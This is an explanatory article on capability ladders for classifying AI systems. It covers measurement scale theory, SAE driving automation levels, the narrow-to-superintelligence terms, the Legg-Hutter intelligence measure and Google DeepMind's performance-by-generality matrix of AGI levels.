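# Capability ladders for classifying AI systems from narrow to superhuman

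## What a capability ladder ranks and how its levels are set

A capability ladder assigns AI systems to ranked levels by what they can do. Some ladders have three levels (narrow, general and superintelligent), while others have five or six, with names like "Competent", "Expert" and "Superhuman". Researchers and AI companies use them to compare models, track progress and decide when a system needs stronger safeguards.

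Two ladders can give the same system very different levels. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, only predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino-acid sequence. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) rates it Level 5, the top of the paper's performance scale, because it does that one job better than the world's leading scientists. On the older ladder, from narrow to general to superintelligent AI, AlphaFold is at the lowest level, below a chatbot that writes passable essays but makes arithmetic mistakes.

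### Four choices

Both ratings of AlphaFold are correct. They differ because the ladders rank different quantities. Every capability ladder involves four choices: the quantity to rank, the reference to compare the machine with, the aggregation rule that turns many results into one level, and the cut points between levels.

Capability ladders usually rank AI systems by performance (how well a system does a given task compared with people), generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance), autonomy (how far it acts without human direction or approval), danger or economic role. Google DeepMind's levels combine performance and generality in a grid. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels rank danger and are modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. OpenAI's five stages, which run from chatbots to systems that do the work of an organisation, come closest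 to ranking economic roles. A single familiar term can cover several quantities. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an AI "agent" and split the idea into five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. A system could be strong on one dimension and weak on another, so "more agentic" does not yet give a single ranking.

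Ladders usually compare systems with humans, but that leaves open which humans to use. Morris and colleagues compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The same system would score at a much higher percentile, and perhaps reach a higher level, if the comparison included all adults worldwide.

The aggregation rule and the cut points matter just as much. Suppose a system outperforms 95% of skilled adults on three tasks but only 20% on a fourth, and a ladder has three levels divided at the 50th and 90th percentiles. If the ladder averages the results, the system scores about 76 and is placed on the middle level. If the ladder uses the weakest result, the system is placed on the bottom level. If a system only has to reach a level on most tasks, it is placed on the top level. These placements differ even though the measurements are the same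 and contain no errors. Moving the lower cut point from 50 to 80 would also drop the averaged result to the bottom level. Setting the start of expertise at the 90th percentile may be sensible, but it is a choice that no fact about the tasks determines.

### What arithmetic the levels allow

Level numbers look like quantities, and people soon start to calculate with them. Psychologists have long debated which calculations make sense. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure human sensation, without agreeing. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) suggested that the committee was arguing about the word "measurement". He defined it as any assignment of numerals to things according to rules, and observed that different rules produce different kinds of scale. These kinds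 differ in how freely one can renumber the scale without losing anything it records.

| Scale | Renumbering that loses nothing | What the numbers support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Counting cases; finding the most common class | Numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | The above, plus medians and percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
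| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | The above, plus means and standard deviations | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | The above, plus ratios such as "twice as much" | Length, weight |

Most capability ladders are ordinal at best, meaning that they rank systems without measuring the distance between levels. Level 4 is above Level 2, but calling a Level 4 system "twice as far along" would require a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Celsius is not a ratio scale either, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 degrees. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A forecast that Level 3 will take another year because Level 2 took a year assumes that the steps are equal, which requires an interval scale.

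Averaging levels fails for the same reason. Suppose two systems are each tested on three tasks using a five-level ladder. One reaches Levels 2, 3 and 5, an average of about 3.3, and the other reaches Level 4 on every task, an average of 4. An ordinal scale fixes only the order of its levels, so the top level could just as well be called "Level 10". That would change nothing about either system, but it would raise the first system's average to 5, above the second's. The medians, 3 and 4, stay in the same order as long as the new numbers keep the levels in order. Averaged percentiles have a similar weakness because percentiles are ranks, and the gap in skill between the 50th and 60th may not match the gap between the 89th and 99th.

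Stevens did not want to ban such averages, since they often lead to fruitful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson object to the typology itself. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, they complain that its modern users leave the original criticisms unanswered and ignore several decades of work on data analysis. Even if much of this is right, the test that matters for AI ladders still holds. A comparison between two systems depends on how the rungs are numbered if it reverses when the top rung gets a different number.

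### When one rung implies the rungs below

A scale is cumulative if a system that reaches Level 4 can also do whatever Levels 1 to 3 require. Many ordinal scales rank systems without being cumulative, but people tend to assume that a ladder is.

The social scientist Louis Guttman worked out the idea in 1944 for survey answers. A classic example asks people whether they would accept immigrants as residents of their country, their town and their neighbourhood, then as next-door neighbours, then as a child's spouse. If the questions form a cumulative scale, anyone who says yes to one of them has said yes to all the earlier ones, so a score of 2 means yes to the first two questions. Guttman laid out such answers in a chart he called a scalogram, with rows for types of person and columns for answers. He showed, in a passage reprinted in *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998), that a set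 of yes-or-no items reflects a single underlying quantity if and only if the answers form a stepped pattern in this chart.

Here is the same check for four invented AI systems and four rungs:

| System | Rung 1: answer school exam questions | Rung 2: write a short program | Rung 3: do a day of office work unaided | Rung 4: prove a new theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | fail | fail |
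| B | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| C | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| D | pass | pass | fail | pass |

Systems A, B and C fit the pattern, so one number fully describes each system's results. D does not fit, so its level depends on the scoring rule. It is at Level 4 if the level is the highest rung passed, Level 3 if it is the number of rungs passed, and Level 2 if it is the last rung passed before the first failure. The results alone also don't determine whether C or D ranks higher, because each passes a rung that the other fails. Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility measures fit as one minus the share of cells that the scores predict wrongly. If the score is the number of rungs passed, two of the sixteen cells are predicted wrongly, both for D, which gives a coefficient of 0.875. That is a respectable fit for the table as a whole, but it is little help in deciding whether to use D for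 office work.

A cumulative scale is therefore a hypothesis about a particular population, and researchers have to test it on that population. Perfect cumulative scales are rare, but approximate ones exist for narrow attributes, such as a specific skill. For example, pupils who can do long division can nearly always add. But the evidence for that order comes from pupils. Most rungs on AI ladders are ordered by how hard people find the tasks, and it is an open question whether the order of difficulty is the same for machines. The unevenness of a system's abilities relative to the human pattern is called jaggedness, and D is a mild case of it.

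### The driving levels

Proposals for AI capability ladders often cite SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels. Morris and colleagues credit these levels with making discussion of policy and progress on autonomous vehicles clearer, and give that as a reason to define levels for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They use AGI to mean an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

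| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited |
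| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Each step down the table transfers one more job to the car, except the last, which removes the limits on where and when it can drive. The scale is therefore cumulative by definition and doesn't need Guttman's check. The committee asked five yes-or-no questions about each feature. In principle, the answers could combine in 32 ways, and the committee gave levels to six of them.

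The levels rank how driving is divided between driver and car, not how well the car drives. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have existed for decades, and they are Level 4 because nobody on board has to be ready to take over. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer but has a lower number. SAE International concedes that the driving role and the driving conditions are separate axes, which it combined into one for simplicity, and it asks people who describe a feature at Levels 1 to 4 to state the conditions along with the level. It also calls the levels nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that they imply no order of merit, technical sophistication or deployment. It is right to warn against reading skill into the numbers, but calling them nominal goes a little far, since the jobs the car takes on clearly do come in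 an order.

SAE International considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests that would establish a car's level of automation, so the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 when it meets a road it cannot handle, and a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 with a safety driver at the wheel. The standard treats the person's role the same way, so someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving still counts as the one who is ready to take over.

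The standard forbids fractional levels such as 2.5 because they blur who is responsible for what, but carmakers sell them anyway. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes an industry that is retreating from Level 3 while hands-free "Level 2+" and even "L2++" systems sell well. BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's facelift of the 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. The reasons include high cost, weak demand and liability, which passes to the manufacturer at Level 3. A company can add a lot of technology to a Level 2 system without taking on that liability. Something similar could happen on an AI ladder wherever reaching a level triggers new duties and the developer has a say in which level its system gets.

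The driving levels are thus a weaker precedent than they seem. They provided a shared vocabulary, which is a reasonable goal for AI too. But a ladder with percentile cut points also requires measuring ability, and the driving levels don't show how to do that because SAE International never set out to measure it.

### Capability, behaviour and deployment

A ladder meant to measure ability needs to distinguish capability from behaviour and deployment. Capability is what a system can do under conditions that bring out its best performance. Behaviour is what it does on a particular occasion. Deployment is how people use it, including the interface, permissions and supervision they choose. A model that refuses a question about nerve agents may well be capable of answering it, and a company may use a highly capable model only as a drafting tool for its lawyers, without letting it act on its own.

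Morris and colleagues deliberately rank systems by capability. They argue that if a system counted as AGI only once it had replaced workers, its level would also depend on law, social acceptance and safety policy. They acknowledge that capability can far exceed performance in practice. They estimate that DALL-E 2, which generates images from text, performs at their "Expert" level but may be only "Competent" in ordinary use, because most people cannot write the prompts that get the best results. Skilled users sold prompts to others on online marketplaces.

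Testers can observe only a system's behaviour. A system that passes a test without having seen the answers beforehand has shown the capability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the system may lack the capability, but the prompt may also have been poor, the model may have declined to try, or the harness (the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a test) may have lacked something the task required. Morris and colleagues propose to show that a system falls short of a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, but this works only if the testers have tried hard enough to make the system succeed.

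## Narrow, general and superintelligent AI

The best-known capability ladder runs from narrow AI, which does one kind of task, through artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. No one designed it as a ladder; different authors introduced its terms over about fifty years, starting with the top level.

### Where the terms come from

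In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, but most later definitions of superintelligence have, like his, covered all intellectual activities.

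The phrase "strong AI" is often taken to mean AGI, but the philosopher John Searle introduced it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind and literally understands things. He contrasted this with weak AI, the view that a computer is a useful tool for studying the mind. Searle's main example was a narrow program that answered questions about short stories. To argue that it understood nothing, he imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for answering Chinese questions. The answers might satisfy a native speaker, but the person wouldn't understand a word. Since the thought experiment grants perfect answers, no test score can settle the dispute, and Searle would deny that even a machine that outperformed everyone at everything was strong AI. Later writers blurred the distinction. Ray Kurzweil,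 for example, used "strong AI" in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) for machines at or above the human level.

The name for the middle level, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), was coined twice. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book, edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, appeared in 2007 with a definition that doesn't mention the human level. It requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability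 to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. A versatile learner much less capable than a person could therefore be an AGI under Goertzel and Pennachin's definition but not under Gubrud's. Current usage mostly follows Gubrud in comparing the machine with people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the top level its standard treatment in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he describes three forms. A speed superintelligence does whatever a human intellect can do, only much faster. For example, a simulated brain running at 10,000 times normal speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far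 outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in roughly the way that people are smarter than other animals. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually build the other two, so the distinction may not last long in practice. It still matters for measurement, because quality has no countable unit, unlike speed and the number of copies.

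### Breadth first, then performance

The three-level ladder treats two different changes as steps on a single scale. Moving from narrow to general AI widens the range of tasks a system can handle, while moving from general to superintelligent AI improves performance on much the same tasks.

Chess programs are as hard to place on that line as AlphaFold. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year of Gubrud's paper, and today's programs play far better than any human. They are usually called narrow, which leaves out how well they play. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) gives more everyday examples. Google's search engine has recalled more facts than any person can for at least a decade, and Excel works out complex financial equations instantly, yet nobody has called either AGI.

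Systems with broad but weak abilities don't fit the categories of narrow, general and superintelligent AI. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would attempt translation, arithmetic, poetry and computer code, but did most of them worse than a competent adult. That range makes "narrow" an odd label, yet GPT-3 was well short of AGI under any definition that requires human-level results.

The sequence from narrow AI to AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is only partly cumulative. A system that is superhuman at virtually all tasks is also at least human-level at most of them, so ASI implies AGI by definition. But an AGI need not match narrow systems at their own tasks. One that played chess like the median adult would lose every game to Deep Blue. "Narrow" describes any system that lacks breadth, however good it is, so it isn't really a level that systems pass on the way to AGI.

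One way to fix this is to put breadth and performance on separate axes. Another is to combine them into one number using a stated formula.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a formula for measuring intelligence that was meant to apply to people, dogs, robots and chatbots alike. They ruled out anything like an IQ score, because IQ only places a person relative to a group. Some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the population of machines changes with every advance in technology, so a score relative to that population would keep shifting. They started instead from an informal definition, distilled from dozens of existing ones, of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

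To make this precise, they borrowed a setting from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. An agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, over and over. Rewards take the place of instructions, much as food does in experiments with animals, because a tester can't assume that every machine understands language. The score of an agent is then

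Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, meaning a rule for choosing its next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, which includes both how the world responds and what it rewards |
| E | The set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward has a fixed limit, here 1 |
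| V(μ, π) | The total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of program length. Some such weighting is unavoidable because E is infinite and, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains, an average over infinitely many environments of unlimited complexity cannot count them all equally. Giving simple environments more weight also builds in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments that carry most of the weight.

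Suppose only three environments existed, each with an unrealistically short program. In the first, the agent has to find out which of two buttons gives a reward. In the second, it has to learn its way through a maze, and in the third, it plays chess.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Chess engine's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |
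| Chess | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 | 0.1 |

The chess engine scores 1/256, or about 0.004. The generalist scores 0.8/8 + 0.6/32 + 0.1/256, or about 0.119, roughly thirty times as much. An agent that was perfect at everything would score about 0.160. The chess engine is near the bottom of this line because it plays perfectly in only one environment, which has a small weight. Breadth and performance both raise the score, and the weights determine how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

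The measure ranks all agents, but it is not a cumulative scale, because a higher-scoring agent can't always do everything a lower-scoring one can. Here the generalist has the higher score but is very bad at chess, which the lower-scoring agent can play.

The weighting of tasks is also rather strange. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the simplest problems get a very high weight. In the toy case, an agent that always found the right button and could do nothing else would score 1/8, or 0.125, and so beat the generalist. A short program can also specify a hard task. Splitting large numbers into their prime factors takes only a few lines to specify, but no one knows a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer.

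Nobody can compute the measure, either. Confirming a value of K(μ) would require ruling out every shorter program that might simulate the environment. Some of those programs never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which ones, a result known as the halting problem. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this incomputability as a major limitation, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the formula as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Researchers have looked for computable substitutes, such as measures of complexity that also count a program's running time, but these give different scores.

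Even with unlimited computing power, the score would depend on the reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and a program's length depends on the machine's language. If the reference machine had the rules of chess built in, chess might need only 2 bits, while the buttons needed 5 and the maze 7. The weights would then be 1/4 for chess, 1/32 for the buttons and 1/128 for the maze. The chess engine would score 0.25 and the generalist about 0.055, reversing their ranking even though the agents and environments are the same.

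The usual reply is that any universal machine can simulate any other with an interpreter program of fixed size, so complexities differ by at most a constant number of bits. That constant matters little for very long programs, but it matters more here because an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity. An interpreter of 100 bits allows the weight to change by a factor of up to 2^100, about 10^30. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial" and refers to a 2015 paper by Jan Leike and Hutter, who concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective in this respect. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that Legg and Hutter had suggested a criterion such as picking the universal machine with the fewest states. Such a criterion would stop anyone from choosing a machine to favour a particular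 agent, but it would not show that the resulting measure of simplicity is the right one for ranking agents by intelligence.

Some researchers object that the Legg-Hutter formula gives an agent the same credit for a reward whether it used a laptop or all the computers in the world. Fletcher and Khan contrast the formula with Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

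### A continuum from AGI to Universal AI

Despite these problems, the measure is back in use for thinking about superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., June 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, places human-level AGI and ASI on a continuum of Legg-Hutter intelligence. It defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI is far above that level on virtually all tasks of human interest, which rules out AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo. The continuum ends in Universal AI, the report's term for the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score.

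Hutter had already described that agent, under the name AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more probable, and revises those probabilities after each observation. At every step it picks the action with the highest expected long-term reward. No agent can have a higher average reward across environments weighted by the same probabilities, though a specialised program may still beat AIXI at a particular task. AIXI is incomputable, so real systems can only approximate it. Brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

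Since the scores form a continuum, Genewein and colleagues see no need for an exact threshold for AGI or ASI, as long as the gap between them is large. That is reasonable for a report about what might follow AGI, because it treats the human level as one point among many, with no reason for progress to stop there. But nobody can compute a given system's score to find where it falls on the continuum, and Genewein and colleagues say that they don't use the measure literally. In practice they place AGI and ASI by comparison with people, which is the kind of relative standard that Legg and Hutter had set out to avoid.

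Their definition of AGI doesn't quite match the measure either. Legg-Hutter intelligence is a weighted average, so strong performance on some tasks can make up for failure on others, whereas the definition requires "median human level on most tasks". A system could in principle have a higher Legg-Hutter score than the median person and still not be an AGI, because it falls short on too many of the tasks that people care about. Genewein and colleagues recognize that real systems have such uneven abilities. They consider current models already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. On this view, reaching AGI is mostly a matter of filling gaps, which a single smoothly rising score would hide.

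The measure covers every computable environment, most of which would mean nothing to a person, while the definition of ASI covers "tasks and domains of human interest and activity". Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, but doing so strictly would invalidate many of the guarantees that make AIXI the endpoint.

Tim Genewein's essay for the DeepMind Institute, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), dated November 2026, presents the continuum of general intelligence to a wider audience, then describes four pathways from AGI to ASI. According to Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, a Romanian news report on the analysis, ASI would consistently outperform teams of specialists in almost every field, including at research that now takes years.

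### Beating every person and losing to a company

That comparison with teams sets a much higher bar than earlier definitions did. Good's machine had to surpass any one person, however clever. Morris and colleagues use ASI for a general system that outperforms 100% of humans, which again means individuals. Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both the Morris paper and *From AGI to ASI*, which later raised the bar.

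Many valuable tasks are too big for one person. No single engineer can design an airliner, so a system could be better at it than every engineer alive and still not produce an aircraft that flies. Boeing produces airliners by employing thousands of engineers. Percentiles can't measure how far the system falls short of the company, because they stop at 100%, which the system reaches by outperforming every individual.

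Genewein and colleagues therefore compare ASI with what a large, well-coordinated group could achieve. As a rough guide, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years, a group about the size of a research field or a large corporation. Ten thousand people for ten years is 100,000 person-years, or about 2,500 full careers. An ASI should reliably outperform such a group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

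The group is also limited to the technology of 2010. Without a fixed date, the bar would rise as people got better tools, and the group could even build an ASI and ask it for the answer. But no one can run the comparison, because it would require hiring ten thousand experts for a decade and denying them everything invented since 2010. The bar therefore gives a sense of scale but no measured human baseline.

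Working in a group helps more with some tasks than others. In 1999 Kasparov won an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from strong young players. For chess, a crowd may be no harder to beat than its best member. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by setting the bar at the best that people could achieve, whether through one outstanding individual or a group of the ideal size. The individual and group bars are close together for tasks like chess and far apart for tasks like building an airliner, which can be divided into many parts.

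A claim that a system is or isn't superintelligent also needs to specify whether "system" means one running copy or all of them. Genewein and colleagues let a single ASI consist of millions of instances working in parallel. One instance of a human-level model would then be an AGI, while a million well-organised copies might be an ASI, even though no copy is any cleverer than before. This is Bostrom's collective superintelligence, and the requirement to produce results in a tenth of the time adds some of his speed superintelligence. Whether large numbers of agents can work together that well is still an open research question, as Genewein and colleagues note.

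Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as the point where adding a large group of people to the system makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected this "human obsolescence" test partly because people might keep improving a powerful AI's results for a long time, which could set the bar far higher. They were also wary of how people would interpret the test, since even an AI that needed no help with its thinking would still need people to decide which results are useful and worthwhile.

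They concede that a system performing at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. No one is an expert in law, surgery, structural engineering and Mandarin poetry, so such a system would surpass every individual in breadth, even if the best specialist in each field could still beat it.

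## Google DeepMind's matrix of performance and generality

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems on a grid, with one axis for performance and another for generality. This avoids a problem with single-axis ladders, which have to rank AlphaFold either above or below a mediocre chatbot. Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind posted the paper in November 2023, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, and revised it in September 2025.

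### Six principles

Morris and colleagues start from nine existing accounts of AGI or something close to it. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. The newest is an essay of October 2023 by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued that the language models of that year already were AGI. The strengths and faults of these nine lead to six principles for any definition of AGI:

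1. Capabilities, not processes. A definition should cover what a system can do and ignore how it does it. A system doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious to qualify, and there is no agreed scientific test for consciousness anyway.
2. Generality and performance. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treated generality as the key property. Morris and colleagues answer that a model which attempts code and mathematics, but is not reliably correct, doesn't yet perform well enough for its breadth to make it an AGI.
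3. Cognitive and metacognitive tasks. An AGI needs no body, so it wouldn't have to pass the psychologist Gary Marcus's proposed test of cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. It does need metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help.
4. Potential, not deployment. A system that can do the work qualifies even if nobody has put it to work.
5. Ecological validity. Tests should resemble things that people value outside the laboratory, including artistic and social things, even if they are harder to score. Mustafa Suleyman's test, in which an AI has a few months to turn $100,000 into $1 million, is suitably complex and realistic but counts only profit.
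6. A path, not an endpoint. A definition should have stages, each with its own tests and its own risks.

The sixth principle lets the matrix accommodate rival definitions of AGI without choosing between them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's AGI corresponds to Level 1. Shane Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, corresponds to Level 2. The definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", comes closest to Level 4. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree entirely about the systems and differ only in which level they call AGI. This is probably the matrix's most useful feature, and it doesn't require precise measurement.

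The principles don't determine a single set of levels. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We From AGI*, took inspiration from the same six and arrived at three levels. "Embryonic" AGI matches or beats people on particular benchmarks, "Superhuman" AGI can fully replace them at real-world tasks, and "Ultimate" AGI can improve itself without human help. They put GPT-4 on the first level and thought that very few systems had reached the second, except in highly specialised domains such as Go. This ranks a superb Go program above a broad language model, so the scheme again mixes breadth and performance, which the second principle was meant to prevent.

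### The matrix

The rows of the matrix are levels of performance. The columns separate systems for "a clearly scoped task or set of tasks" from systems for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The examples date from 2023 and early 2024.

| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software; compilers | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
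| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems, such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; IBM's Watson; detectors of abusive comments; the best language models on some tasks | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
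| 4: Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue; AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold; AlphaZero; Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence, not yet achieved |

The 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". Google DeepMind's safety researchers had already adopted the new name that April, in a paper discussed below. "Virtuoso AGI" in older articles and "Exceptional AGI" in newer ones refer to the same level.

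Morris and colleagues roughly estimated the level of each example system from published descriptions and people's experience with the products. They note that an unambiguous classification would need a standard set of tasks. Some placements are easy to question. For example, Deep Blue and AlphaGo are on Level 4 even though each defeated one of the best human players of its time, presumably because each also lost a game in the match.

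Level 0 is odder because it doesn't measure performance. Calculator software multiplies faster and more accurately than any person, and outperforming everyone is the test for Level 5. Morris and colleagues put it on Level 0 because they don't count it as AI. They do count SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that used hand-written rules to move blocks in a simulated world, and put it on Level 1. This distinction depends on which mechanisms count as AI, even though the first principle was meant to keep mechanisms out of the definition. It does little harm in practice, since few people need to classify a calculator.

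### From test results to a cell

To place a system, testers would choose a set of tasks, give each one to the system and to adults with the relevant skill, and work out what percentage of the adults the system beats. That percentage sets the system's level on the task, so 60 is Competent and 93 is Expert. A system that scores under 50 is on Level 1, provided it does at least as well as someone without the skill. The system's overall level is the highest one it reaches on most of the tasks. If the tasks cover a wide range, the system belongs in the general column at that level. A program built for a single job has only one result, which sets its overall level.

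Morris and colleagues classified the leading language models of September 2023, such as ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2, as Level 1 General AI, or "Emerging AGI". The models were Competent at writing short essays and simple code, but still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and anything that required factual accuracy. They would remain at Level 1 until they became Competent at a broader set of tasks.

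That judgement was about models that are now three years old, and it was not based on a standard test. People still cite it in the present tense. Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the framework places frontier language models at "Emerging AGI", as though the entry covered today's frontier models.

The same models also appear under Competent Narrow AI, which includes the best language models "for a subset of tasks", such as writing essays and simple code. Competent Narrow AI describes the models at their best tasks, while Emerging AGI describes them at most tasks. The two placements are easy to misread because their names sound like opposite answers to the question of whether ChatGPT was an AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, describes the verdict on current systems as "Competent" narrow AI rather than any level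 of genuine AGI, although their overall placement was Emerging AGI.

The names can also confuse readers because every AI system in the general column has "AGI" in its label, even at the lowest level. Morris and colleagues think most earlier ideas of AGI fit Level 2 best. A headline saying that a company has built an "Emerging AGI" would therefore mislead most readers, even if it were correct under the matrix.

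The levels are cumulative, so an Expert AGI also qualifies as a Competent AGI. A system that beats 90% of skilled adults at a task also beats 50% of them. But a system only has to reach a level on most tasks, and these can be different tasks for different systems, so an Expert AGI could fail at a job that some Competent AGI does well.

### What counts as most tasks

Nobody can carry out this procedure yet, because Morris and colleagues don't propose a benchmark. They consider designing one too complex for a single paper and want people from other organisations and disciplines to take part. They describe what a benchmark should contain and list several questions its designers would have to answer.

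A benchmark for placing systems on the matrix would first need a set of tasks. "Levels of AGI" proposes covering language, mathematics, logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and the ability to learn, with open-ended and interactive tasks as well as questions that a computer can mark. Psychologists have tests for many of these abilities, but a test that works on people may measure something else in a machine, so each one would need checking first. No list could include everything a general system might do, so testers would have to keep adding tasks to a "living" benchmark. This makes it harder to train a model for the test, but a system could also drop a level without having changed.

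The second question is how many tasks a system has to pass, and the wording varies. The rule for assigning levels refers to "most" cognitive tasks, and a later passage refers to "the majority" of the benchmark. The share suggested in a footnote is "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. A system that reaches the 50th percentile on 70% of tasks would be a Competent AGI under the first two wordings but probably not the third. The test for ruling a level out is stricter still, since failing "several" tasks that people can typically do is enough. On a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, that would push the required share close to 100%.

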